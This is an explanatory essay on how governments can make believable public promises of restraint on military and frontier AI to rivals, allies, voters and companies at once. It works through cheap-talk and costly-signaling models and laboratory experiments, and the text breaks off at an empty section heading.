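# Declaring restraint on military and frontier AI to several audiences at once

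## Who hears a government's promise to hold back on AI

On the morning of 24 September 2026, US president Donald Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that earlier that week Trump's Treasury secretary had met a Chinese vice premier and the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. The article also reported that China's commerce ministry had now announced that a first dialogue on AI had taken place.

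Beijing could read both messages, and so could American voters, Congress, allied governments and the AI companies. The same thing happens, usually less obviously, whenever a government makes a *declaration of restraint*, a statement that it will not do, or will limit, something it could do with AI. It might promise never to let a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, or not to train models beyond a certain capability. An *audience* here means any group that hears the declaration and can act on it in a way that matters to the government.

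### Four audiences

If a rival state believes that the other side will stay out of some field, it can stay out too, or at least move more slowly. If it doesn't believe this, it will hurry, and in the worst case it may attack while it still can. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince other states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they have less reason to start a preventive war. This restraint is narrow, since the United States would still build the systems and would give up only one use of them. The specialists Patell and Guest cite disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

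Allies either rely on the promise or hedge against it. Relying can be as simple as signing. Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore were among the states that had joined the American political declaration on military AI by the time Washington updated it in November 2023. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes that document as neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework. Hedging is slower and harder to see. An ally that depends on American protection may conclude that a United States that limits itself will protect it less well, and then spend more on its own weapons or mend its relations with the rival.

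At home, voters and legislators can reward or punish a leader for the promise. A legislature can also write the promise into law or fund what the leader promised not to do. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force, at a time when the Secretary of War wants the armed forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed". If Congress did so, foreign governments would probably give the statute more weight than anything the president had declared.

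Finally, AI companies can respond by building within the declared limit, refusing government work, or moving money and staff to a country with looser rules. Unlike a nuclear power's promise about weapons it owns, a government's promise of restraint in AI largely concerns systems that companies design, train and sell. Rivals may not distinguish between those companies and the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote, even though the laboratory is in London. Companies are therefore both an audience for the promise and part of the message. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that commitments gain credibility when officials and company leaders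 send compatible messages. It also warned that companies may assess the cost of a signal differently from governments.

Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, an essay on AI and crisis signaling, advises officials to decide how humans and machines should divide military work and to communicate this to both allies and adversaries. The advice is sound but can be difficult to follow, because the government may want the adversary to relax and the ally to stay confident, and a sentence that achieves one can undo the other. A government faces a *multiple-audience problem* when a single statement reaches audiences whose reactions it wants to move in different directions.

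### Why a bare promise carries little weight

A government has *private information* about its plans, budgets and test results, which outsiders have to guess at. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to show how such information can lead to war. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. He had better evidence, because Japan had a far superior intelligence service and he knew his own army well, while the world had barely seen it fight. Japan was willing to compromise, and Russia might have been too if it had known the odds. But Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and Japan could not explain how it meant to win without spoiling its plan. Similarly, a government that wanted to prove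 what its AI systems cannot do might have to reveal how it builds them.

Nor can outsiders simply ask, because a government often gains by giving a false answer, a problem known as the *incentive to misrepresent*. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had already dismissed such warnings, writing that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia had reason to talk tough whether or not it would fight, so the warning had very little effect on the Germans. With a promise to hold back on AI, the temptation is to sound modest instead. A government that means to exploit its lead has every reason to do so until it has that lead, since a frightened rival might act first. Patell and Guest point out that such a government gains even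 more from keeping its rival calm than a sincere government does.

In Fearon's formal version of the argument, state A decides how much to demand from state B without knowing how willing B is to fight. Suppose B can first announce anything it likes without penalty. If A demanded less after one announcement than after the others, B would make that announcement however willing it was to fight, and A would learn nothing from it. So in equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone), and as long as A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

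Economists call announcements of this sort *cheap talk*, which Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, define as talk that is not verifiable, not binding and not directly costly. Such talk can still convey information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows her own ability while the firm hiring her does not. If she is able, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the easy one 0; if she is not, the demanding job is worth 0 and the easy one 1. She tells the truth, and the firm can believe her, because the wrong job would hurt her as well. If the demanding job were instead worth 2 to her whatever her ability, the firm would learn nothing from her claim, since she would say she was able either way. In intermediate cases, where she would like to exaggerate only a little, vague claims can be believable when exact ones are not.

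A government that promises restraint to a rival alone is usually in the position of the second Sally, because it wants the rival to relax whether or not it intends to keep the promise. Farrell and Gibbons asked whether a second listener changes this.

The usual remedy is a *costly signal*, a statement or act that would hurt an insincere sender more than a sincere one. For example, letting foreign inspectors into data centers would inconvenience a government with nothing to hide, but it could expose one that was secretly training a forbidden model.

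An *audience cost* is the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for going back on a public statement. A prime minister who vows in parliament that no weapon will fire without a human order, and then fields one that does, has to answer to the members who applauded the promise and the allies who relied on it. A leader who arranges in advance to suffer such damage if she breaks her word is *tying hands*. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had been crucial in any of them. Patell and Guest raise a further doubt about promises made to an adversary. They think it unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign rival, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. But they also cite a 2025 survey experiment that concluded audience costs can make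 assurances credible.

### Four ways to pay

CSET sorted costly signals in AI into four mechanisms, using a scheme from the political scientist Kai Quek. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) classified signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether that cost depends on the sender keeping its word. Earlier writers had named only two of the four resulting mechanisms.

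| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | CSET's examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who breaks it pays | Unilateral policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
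| Installment costs | Later, in one payment or many | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, a sender who keeps it gets something back | Investment in more interpretable models, help in developing AI investment standards, alternative design principles |

Quek's own examples are military. Building a nuclear base on an ally's soil is a sunk cost, and maintaining it adds installment costs. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because the state pays for them in advance, but they lower its losses if it carries out its threat and goes to war.

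Some of the AI examples fit their categories only loosely. Licensing rules mainly burden companies, so they are evidence of a government's sincerity only to the extent that the companies' complaints hurt it. A policy statement ties a government's hands only if somebody will punish it for a breach, and is otherwise cheap talk. Some audiences for a declaration of restraint therefore make it believable to the others by being willing to punish a breach.

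In December 2017, Quek tested the four mechanisms at different levels of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that X's signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. The participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, and credibility jumped only at 10. Reducible costs raised credibility at both levels. The participants were judging an abstract threat, so the ranking of the mechanisms may not apply to promises of restraint. Still, the weak effect of small costs is a reason to doubt that a token gesture will reassure anyone.

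Patell and Guest, who do study promises of restraint, are harsher about two of the four, sunk costs and installment costs. If a country were about to gain an AI advantage so large that it could impose its will on others at almost no risk, an aggressive government would accept any sunk or installment cost that a restrained one would, then strike later, because those costs do nothing to make striking less attractive. Tied hands help only if the penalty for a breach exceeds the aggressor's gain, and a state that dominant may no longer care what others think of it. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. A country could, for instance, put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, but the sum might have to be enormous, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

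All this assumes a rival who is certain that the United States will gain such an advantage and use it for conquest. A rival needs much less convincing if it doubts that the advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it that way. Several modest measures together may then be enough.

### Where the ideas came from

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, argued in 1960 that a state's power over an adversary may depend on its ability to bind itself. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis noted that governments ought to discount signals that a bluffer could send just as easily, yet much of international politics consists of them. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, added domestic audiences by describing leaders who bargain abroad and at home at the same time. A year later Farrell and Gibbons worked out how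 one listener's presence changes what a speaker can credibly tell another. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled crises in which leaders suffer more for backing down the longer the public confrontation has lasted, and inferred that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separated tying hands from sinking costs and found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, Fearon's analysis clarified a distinction between commitment and signaling that scholars had often confused. Most of this work on crises concerns threats. A promise of restraint instead commits a government not to act, and some of the results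 don't carry over, as the case of sunk costs shows.

### The order of work

A drafter takes the steps below in order. Someone who judges a finished declaration takes the same steps with the text in hand.

1. List the audiences, what each can do, and what the government would like each to do. If the wishes all point the same way, there is no multiple-audience problem.
2. Test whether one public statement can inform all of them, which comes down to whether the government would gain by lying when everyone is listening.
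3. Work out what rivals and allies will infer from the promise, including from whatever it leaves out.
4. Do the same for voters, legislators and companies, who can enforce the promise or wreck it.
5. Choose what to promise. It could be a limit on a use, on a capability or on the pace of development, or a duty to report accidents.
6. Choose the words, and above all how exact they should be.
7. Choose the channel, and who learns of the promise before whom.
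8. Check the result against what each audience then does. A rival's warm reply is cheap talk too, so its budgets and deployments are better evidence.

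## Testing whether one public statement can inform two audiences

Suppose a government declares that it will keep its military AI below some limit. Whether or not it keeps the limit, it wants its rival to hold back and its ally to go on relying on it, so neither could believe the declaration if it were made in private. Farrell and Gibbons showed that both may still have good reason to believe it if the government addresses them together. In other cases, a rival who could have trusted a private message can learn nothing from a public one. The outcome depends on four quantities, which a drafter can estimate at least roughly.

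### The model

The world is in one of two states. In state 1, the government will keep its limit (it is restrained), and in state 2, it will not (it is unrestrained). The government knows the state, but its listeners, the rival and the ally, know only how likely each state is. After the government speaks, the rival chooses whether to hold back or race, and the ally chooses whether to hedge or rely on the government as before.

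Each listener's best action depends on whether the limit is real. The rival prefers to hold back if it is and to race if it isn't. The ally prefers to hedge if its protector is about to limit itself, and to rely on it otherwise. Farrell and Gibbons leave out listeners who would act the same way in either case, because the government can ignore them.

The government's payoff has two parts, one from each listener, which simply add up. Farrell and Gibbons set each part to zero whenever the listener's action does not fit the state, which is what happens when a listener believes a lie. They lose nothing by this, since the temptation to lie depends only on the difference between the two outcomes. That leaves four numbers:

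- v₁ is what a restrained government gains if the rival holds back instead of racing.
- v₂ is what an unrestrained government gains if the rival races instead of holding back.
- w₁ is what a restrained government gains if the ally hedges instead of relying.
- w₂ is what an unrestrained government gains if the ally relies instead of hedging.

A negative number means that the government would rather mislead that listener in that state.

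Suppose the government talks privately with the rival, and the rival believes whatever it hears. In state 1, the government gets v₁ from telling the truth and 0 from lying, so it tells the truth if v₁ is at least zero. In state 2, it tells the truth if v₂ is at least zero. The rival's trust is therefore sensible only if v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero. If v₂ were negative, an unrestrained government would promise restraint as readily as a restrained one, and the rival would learn nothing from the promise. The same condition applies to a private talk with the ally, with w₁ and w₂ in place of v₁ and v₂.

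In public, the government cannot tell the truth to one listener and lie to the other. The truth earns it v₁ + w₁ in state 1 and v₂ + w₂ in state 2, while a lie again earns 0. Both listeners can therefore believe a public statement if

v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

When these conditions hold, there is a *separating equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which different kinds of government say different things and the listeners learn the truth. When they fail, and the government does not choose its words at random, the only equilibrium left is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which every kind of government says the same thing and the listeners learn nothing. A pooling equilibrium also exists when the conditions hold, because a government that expects to be ignored has no reason to choose its words with care, which leaves the audiences no reason to listen. So a declaration that passes the test can inform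 both audiences but is not guaranteed to.

The test does not depend on the listeners' prior beliefs, so a public promise can be believable even to a rival who had thought restraint very unlikely. The message for state 2 can be a refusal to sign a declaration that others are signing, rather than a confession, provided that a restrained government would have signed.

### Five cases

All payoffs below are illustrative. Let v = (4, −2) be the government's payoffs from the rival's response and w = (−1, 3) its payoffs from the ally's, with the payoff to a restrained government listed first. A restrained government gains 4 if the rival also holds back, and an unrestrained one loses 2 if the rival learns the truth and races. A restrained government loses 1 if the ally hedges, and an unrestrained one gains 3 if the ally knows there is no real limit and keeps relying on the government.

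Each pair contains a negative number, so private talk fails with both listeners. An unrestrained government would lie to the rival, and a restrained one would lie to the ally by hinting that the limit isn't serious. A public statement works because both public sums are positive: 4 − 1 = 3 and −2 + 3 = 1. An unrestrained government could calm the rival with a false promise, but the ally would also hear it and start to hedge, and the government would lose more than it gained. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*, because each listener's presence makes the government's words to the other believable.

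Mutual discipline requires that the government be tempted to fool the rival in one state and the ally in the other. Private talk with the rival fails, so at least one v is negative, and the w in the same state must be positive for their sum to be non-negative. Private talk with the ally also fails, so the other w must be negative, and the other v must then be positive. Promises of restraint in AI often roughly fit this pattern. A government that would break its promise has reason to hide that from its rival, and one that would keep it may have reason to hide that from its allies. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. Neither audience should believe what the firm says in private, but a statement to both at once may be honest.

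Now suppose the ally is more exposed and would respond to a real limit by seeking nuclear weapons, so w₁ falls from −1 to −5 and the sum in state 1 becomes −1. A restrained government would rather deny its restraint in public than lose the ally, so its denial would sound just like an unrestrained government's. Neither public nor private statements can then inform either audience.

The government might want to be honest in both states if it faced a different rival, such as one it feared would attack in a panic on discovering a secret program late. Let v = (2, 1), so that a private talk with the rival works, and let w = (−3, 1). The sum in state 1 is again −1. A restrained government could have told the rival in private that it would hold back, but if it says so in public, it loses more with the ally than it gains with the rival. This is *subversion*, in which the presence of one audience makes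 it impossible to communicate honestly with the other. Farrell and Gibbons suspected that summits and treaty talks are often like this, and that statesmen who had to negotiate entirely in public might be left with "vacuous posturing".

Suppose instead that the ally's hedging would lower a restrained government's payoff by only 1. The sums are then 1 and 2, and the public statement can again inform both audiences. The ally could not have trusted a private message, but it learns the truth from the public one because the rival is also listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this *one-sided discipline*. If a restrained government wanted its ally to arm itself, w₁ would be positive and the government could be honest in any setting.

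| Case | v₁, v₂ (rival) | w₁, w₂ (ally) | Does private talk work? | Public sums | Does public talk work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | With both | 3, 2 | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 2, 1 | −1, 1 | With the rival only | 1, 2 | Yes |
| Subversion | 2, 1 | −3, 1 | With the rival only | −1, 2 | No |
| Mutual discipline | 4, −2 | −1, 3 | With neither | 3, 1 | Yes |
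| No communication | 4, −2 | −5, 3 | With neither | −1, 1 | No |

If private talk works with both listeners, public talk works too, because the sum of two non-negative numbers cannot be negative.

A drafter can use the test without exact numbers by answering two questions. If we keep the limit, would the rival's restraint help us more than the ally's hedging would hurt us? If we don't keep it, would a worried ally hurt us more than an unsuspecting rival would help us? If both answers are yes, a public statement can be honest. Officials will probably find the second question harder, since they have to work out what their government would do if it were acting in bad faith.

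Each additional audience adds another term to the sum. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, a master's thesis at Central European University, McLean (2008) extended the model to three listeners and found situations in which the speaker could be honest with one of them only if all three were present. In her example, a politician tells voters the truth only because foreign investors and the European Union are both listening. An extra audience could also make the public statement work in the exposed-ally example, where the sums were −1 and 1. Voters who value restraint might give a restrained government support worth 2, which would raise the sum in state 1 to 1. The statement would then work as long as an unrestrained government gained less than 1 from fooling those voters.

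### When a government prefers to stay vague

A government that could inform both audiences may not want to. With a single listener who has only two possible actions, being believed never leaves the government worse off, because it can bring about either action by choosing what to say, including the one the listener would have taken anyway.

The rival can hold back or race, and the ally can rely on the government or hedge, which makes four combinations. A public statement that both believe can bring about only two of them. Either the rival holds back and the ally hedges, or the rival races and the ally relies. The government would like the rival to hold back while the ally relies, which silence can sometimes achieve but no believable statement can.

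Suppose both listeners think there is a 50 percent chance that the government will keep its limit. The rival will hold back if the chance is at least 40 percent, and the ally will hedge only if the chance is at least 60 percent. Without further information, the rival holds back and the ally relies on the government. Farrell and Gibbons call this situation *incoherent*, because one listener acts as if it believed in state 1 and the other as if it believed in state 2. Both responses are rational, because the listeners fear different mistakes even though they agree on the odds.

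The thresholds depend on the listeners' payoffs. If the rival gains x₁ by holding back when the limit is real and x₂ by racing when it isn't, it holds back when the probability that the limit is real exceeds x₂ / (x₁ + x₂). With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, that threshold is 40 percent. The ally's threshold for hedging has the same form, and is 60 percent if the ally gains 2 by hedging when the limit is real and 3 by relying when it isn't. The situation is incoherent when the listeners' shared estimate of the probability that the limit is real falls between the two thresholds.

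Here is what silence would earn the government in the mutual-discipline example, where v = (4, −2) and w = (−1, 3), depending on what the listeners do when they learn nothing:

| What the listeners do if they learn nothing | Restrained government gets | Unrestrained government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back, ally relies | 4 | 3 |
| Rival holds back, ally hedges | 3 | 0 |
| Rival races, ally relies | 0 | 1 |
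| Rival races, ally hedges | −1 | −2 |
| *For comparison: an honest public statement* | 3 | 1 |

If the rival would hold back and the ally would rely without a public statement, silence gives a restrained government a payoff of 4 and an unrestrained one 3, while candor gives them 3 and 1. Even a government that intends to keep its limit therefore does better by not saying so. By speaking, a restrained government would lose the ally's reliance (w₁ = −1), and an unrestrained one would lose the rival's restraint (v₂ = −2). Private talk failed because of these same negative values. A public statement would tell both listeners something they could not learn in private, which is why the government may want to avoid it.

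Farrell and Gibbons describe a government that plans to build a highway through one of two neighborhoods. While the route is secret, the residents of both may go on investing in their homes. Farrell and Gibbons predict that a speaker in this position may refuse to speak in public but still be willing to talk to each listener alone, since the private statements will be meaningless anyway. Someone judging a government's sincerity can look for this pattern. If officials privately reassure the rival and the ally but will not repeat either assurance in public, the assurances probably contain very little information.

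To stay vague, the government has to use the same words whether or not it intends to keep the limit. If only governments that didn't intend to keep it stayed silent, others could infer their intentions from their silence. A government can promise to develop AI "responsibly" in either case, which may be one reason real declarations are often worded so loosely.

The appeal of vagueness depends heavily on how nervous the listeners are. A rival that dreads falling behind might hold back only if it were 90 percent sure of the limit. At even odds it would race while the ally would still rely, so a restrained government would get 0 from silence instead of 4, but still 3 from candor. Farrell and Gibbons expect listeners to learn the truth in such cases, because the restrained government can credibly argue that it gains by being believed and that an unrestrained government would not gain by making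 the same speech. In the example, the unrestrained government would get 0 from the false promise and 1 from keeping quiet. If the ally is nervous as well, silence is the worst choice for both kinds of government. A rival in an AI race is more likely to be frightened than relaxed, so vagueness is probably less rewarding for a restrained government than the highway example suggests.

Vagueness is also unstable under one-sided discipline, even with calm listeners. With v = (2, 1) and w = (−1, 1), a restrained government gets 2 from silence and 1 from candor, so it prefers silence. An unrestrained government gets 1 from silence and 2 from candor, so it speaks up. Listeners can then tell that any government still silent is restrained.

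### A test in the laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested whether people behave as the model predicts, using 48 Princeton students in four sessions of twelve. In each round a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then announced "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. The listeners chose between two actions, and everyone earned points worth four cents each.

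The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, using six different payoff tables. Then they played 20 rounds in groups of three, with one sender and two listeners who received the same message. Battaglini and Makarov built each three-person game by joining two of the games for pairs, to compare what a sender said to a listener alone with what the sender said when someone else was listening. The groups and roles changed at random every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

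In the mutual-discipline game, for example, the sender would lose 10 points if listener 1 learned the truth after heads, and 10 if listener 2 learned it after tails. In the other two combinations, the truth gained the sender 20 points. The public sums were therefore 10 in both states. Where the theory predicts that messages carry no information, a sender should tell the truth about half the time and a listener should act on the message about half the time. The results for the five cases, rounded to whole percentages, were:

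| Case | Truthful in private, with listener 1 and listener 2 | Truthful in public (prediction) | Listener 1 acted on the public message | Listener 2 acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97%, 96% | 100% (100%) | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96%, 72% | 92% (100%) | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43%, 63% | 94% (100%) | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 97%, 72% | 80% (50%) | 22% | 69% |
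| No communication | 72%, 63% | 56% (50%) | 55% | 70% |

Each of the five games allows two comparisons between public and private talk, one for each listener. In all ten, the senders changed their behavior, or kept it the same, as the theory predicts. The largest change came in mutual discipline, the case closest to a promise of restraint in AI, where senders told the truth around half the time in private and 94 percent of the time in public.

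Listeners followed the theory in eight of the ten comparisons. One of the two exceptions is minor. In the mutual-discipline game, listener 2 believed public messages slightly more often than private ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because listeners already trusted private messages too much.

The other exception matters more for declarations of restraint. Under one-sided discipline, listener 2's interests were directly opposed to the sender's, but the sender had more to gain from telling listener 1 the truth than from misleading listener 2. So listener 2 should have believed the message. Senders were truthful 92 percent of the time, but listener 2 acted on what they said only 17 percent of the time, even less than in private. Battaglini and Makarov think these players focused on their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other listener. A rival that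 sees a government purely as an enemy could easily make the same mistake and dismiss a promise that was believable because the government had also made it to its allies.

Subversion also led to excessive suspicion. Listener 1, who had believed the sender almost every time in private, acted on only 22 percent of the public messages, though 80 percent of them were true.

The players made fewer of these errors in later rounds, and they improved fastest in the games where they had started out worst. *Cheap talk with multiple audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2014), the journal version, also reports that some players were systematically truthful as senders and trusting as listeners. Governments get much less practice than the students did, since a rival may see a handful of major AI declarations in a decade, each with different stakes.

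### Limits that come in degrees

A government might stop developing a technology, restrict it moderately or not restrict it at all. Farrell and Gibbons noted that with three states rather than two, a public statement may reveal one without distinguishing between the other two, so discipline and subversion are no longer clearly distinct.

McLean worked out this version of the model and found a case that cannot occur with two states. In this case, which McLean calls mutual subversion, the speaker can pass some information to each listener in private but none in public.

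An AI example, again with illustrative numbers, shows how this happens. The government plans a strict limit, a moderate limit or no limit, and each listener has three actions, one suited to each plan. If the rival learns the true plan and chooses the action suited to it, the government gets 2 for a strict limit, 1 for a moderate limit and −4 for no limit. If the ally does the same, the government gets −3, 1 and 2. The government gets 0 from any listener whose action doesn't suit the plan.

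In private, the government can honestly tell the rival that it has a strict limit if it does, and otherwise say nothing definite. Suppose a rival who hears nothing definite prepares for a moderate limit. Then a government with a moderate limit or no limit has no reason to claim a strict one. Similarly, the government can honestly tell the ally that it has no limit if that is true, and otherwise say nothing definite.

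Telling the truth publicly is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to a government planning a strict limit, 1 + 1 = 2 to one planning a moderate limit, and −4 + 2 = −2 to one planning no limit. A government with either extreme plan would therefore lose by announcing it. A government could hope to reveal only a moderate plan, by saying "moderate" when that is true and "not moderate" otherwise. But a listener who hears "not moderate" has to guess which extreme it is. If the rival would then prepare for no limit, or the ally for a strict one, at least one kind of extreme government does better by calling its plan moderate, so the public statement no longer informs either audience.

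McLean's own example is an organizer seeking money from two sponsors with opposed politics. In a private meeting, the organizer can tell either sponsor that the plan is the project that sponsor likes best, if that is true. In front of both, the organizer can say only something empty. A government that promises a hard cap to a rival and freedom of action to an ally may be in a similar position. The two-state test can wrongly suggest that whatever works in two private meetings will also work in public, so a drafter whose limit comes in degrees should not rely on it alone.

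Partial disclosure can also help. In McLean's version of a promotion contest, a boss may give the job to either of two employees or to an outsider, and wants both employees to stay. The boss does best by announcing whether the job will go to an insider, without saying which one. Likewise, a government might be exact about the part of its plan that both audiences welcome, such as human control over nuclear launch, and vague about the part that divides them.

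### Reputation and linked decisions

Farrell and Gibbons set aside reputation, which might lead a government to tell the truth against its short-term interest. But reputation doesn't always make honesty easier. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014), in *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, modeled someone who acts repeatedly before two audiences with different preferences. When both audiences see the same outcomes, concern for reputation leaves her better off in the long run than if each encounter stood alone. When they see different outcomes, it leaves her worse off, and she may do best to give up on her reputation with one audience and concentrate on the other.

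Their model is about conduct, so it applies to promises only by analogy, but it suggests a difficulty with AI. A rival and an ally may both see the weapons a government parades, but the ally may also receive classified briefings about the government's software, while the rival has to depend on spies. Each then sees a different record of kept promises, and the government may have trouble maintaining a good one with both.

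The model also assumes that neither listener cares what the other does. This is a strong assumption for a rival and an ally, since an ally has more reason to hedge if it expects the rival to race. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, Li and Peeters (2016) used an experiment with 216 students at Maastricht University to study listeners whose decisions affect one another. The sender played an established firm that knew whether its market was small, medium or large. The two listeners played firms deciding whether to enter. A small market had room for neither of them, a medium market for one, and a large market for both. The sender always wanted to keep them out, so in theory its messages should have carried no information.

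The messages did carry some information. Senders claimed that the market was small 69 percent of the time when it was small and 59 percent of the time when it was large. Listeners entered more often when the sender described a bigger market, but they gained almost nothing from the messages. The number of entrants was right for the market 34 percent of the time with messages, 32 percent without any information, and 80 percent when everyone knew the market's size. Li and Peeters suggest that the listeners were too cautious, perhaps because each had to worry about the other's choice as well as the sender's honesty. An ally might likewise partly believe a declaration and still act much as if it had not heard it.

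Audiences may also decide together, as when a legislature votes on a treaty. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) models a leader who studies a project, proposes it and needs a minimum number of members to accept. In private, a leader who has decided to propose will send each member whatever message is most likely to win their vote, so members learn nothing from the messages beyond the proposal itself. The leader can therefore achieve in public anything achievable in private. Public talk can achieve more when two members each share some of the leader's interests but conflict with each other, because the leader can win one member's trust by openly siding with them. In the original model, where listeners decide separately, either kind of talk can be better, and *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) shows that a speaker may convey more by combining them.

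The hardest assumption to satisfy in practice is that everyone knows all four payoffs. The students in the Princeton laboratory could read them off a table, but a rival government has to guess them. In the mutual-discipline example, the promise is believable because an unrestrained government would gain 3 from an ally that relies on it, more than the 2 it would lose from a rival that races. If the rival estimates that gain at 1, it calculates a sum of −1 and concludes that an unrestrained government would make the same promise. It will then ignore the declaration, even if it is honest. The government therefore has to convince its rival of how much it values its ally before the rival will believe what it says about AI.

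## What rivals and allies infer from the same promise

The two-audience model reduces each listener to a pair of numbers, but those numbers reflect different fears. When a government promises restraint in AI, a rival wants to know whether that government has become less dangerous, while an ally wants to know whether it will still fight for them. The rival also has good reasons to doubt that the limit is real.

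### Why threats are easier to believe than reassurance

Political scientists mostly agree that a state can convince an adversary it is willing to fight, but many doubt that it can convince one it means no harm. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains this by comparing two kinds of exchange. In *reassurance*, a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with its rival's, so that the rival won't take costly precautions against it. In *coercive bargaining*, for instance over a disputed island, it tries to show that their goals clash and that it cares enough to fight. A state therefore has an incentive to seem friendlier than it is in reassurance and tougher than it is in bargaining.

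A state needs to reassure its rival only if the rival can protect itself in ways that hurt the state, such as arming or striking first. The rival must also be unsure of the state's aims, and those aims can't be so hostile that the state would rather seize what it wants immediately. Competition in AI probably meets these conditions. Each side can speed up its own development, cut off the other's supplies or sabotage its projects, and neither can be sure what the other would do with a decisive lead.

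Yoder finds three obstacles to reassurance that are smaller or absent in bargaining. One is a shift in power. A weak state has to behave well whatever its intentions, so its good behavior is weak evidence of what it will do when it is strong. In the early 2000s, China had done little to challenge the international order, but some American observers pointed out that even a hostile China would have cooperated then, to avoid containment and keep growing. The United States could not tell whether China was hostile, and hedged. Growing power makes a state's threats more credible, however, because a state willing to fight now will be more willing later. A government that expects AI to increase its power is a rising state in this sense, and its rival will discount any promise it makes before its power grows.

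Another obstacle is that restraint is risky even for an honest government. A leader who publicly commits to defending a territory, and means it, never suffers the penalty for backing down, and the weapons she buys to support her commitment will be useful if war comes. But a government that cuts its forces or passes up a chance to expand becomes more vulnerable to its rival and to everyone else. If it stopped building AI for offensive cyber operations, for example, it would lose a tool against all its opponents, even if it meant to reassure only one. Honest governments therefore tend to offer small gestures, which dishonest ones can easily copy.

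A state can sometimes avoid this problem by investing only in defensive weapons, but outsiders must be able to tell them from offensive ones. Yoder notes that this is often impossible with a period's leading weapons. It is also hard with AI, since a model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair or exploit them.

Finally, a rival may not know which of the government's aims explains its behavior. China might want control of the South China Sea for its natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States cares far more about the military balance and the shipping lanes than about the rest, so China has reason to stress national identity whatever its real motive. In bargaining, though, states are usually honest about what they care about most, because they want concessions on that rather than on something else. Rivals can also read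 too much into unfriendly behavior. The United States quarreled with Britain over the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century, but once those disputes were settled in its favor, the two countries' wider goals turned out to be largely compatible.

This last obstacle is serious for AI declarations. A promise that humans will always control nuclear launches may show only that a government fears accidents. A rival might be much more worried that the government will use AI to find the rival's missile submarines, and it can infer nothing about that from the promise.

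Yoder also considers who would punish a government for breaking a promise of restraint. Voters are unreliable, since experiments find that they punish leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or not at all. Allies might punish it, because a government that breaks its word to one state could break its word to them. But those allies would need to be important to the government, able to leave the alliance, and unhappy that the government had stopped cooperating with the rival. An ally that disliked the limit from the start would probably be relieved to see it go, so the allies most frightened by a declaration are the least useful for enforcing it.

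Reassurance is still possible, and the rival can help. Yoder suggests that the rival could impose mild containment whatever the government says, so that a hostile government has less to gain from lying. The rival could also withdraw from a region and watch what the government does with its new freedom.

### Good intent, weakness or deception

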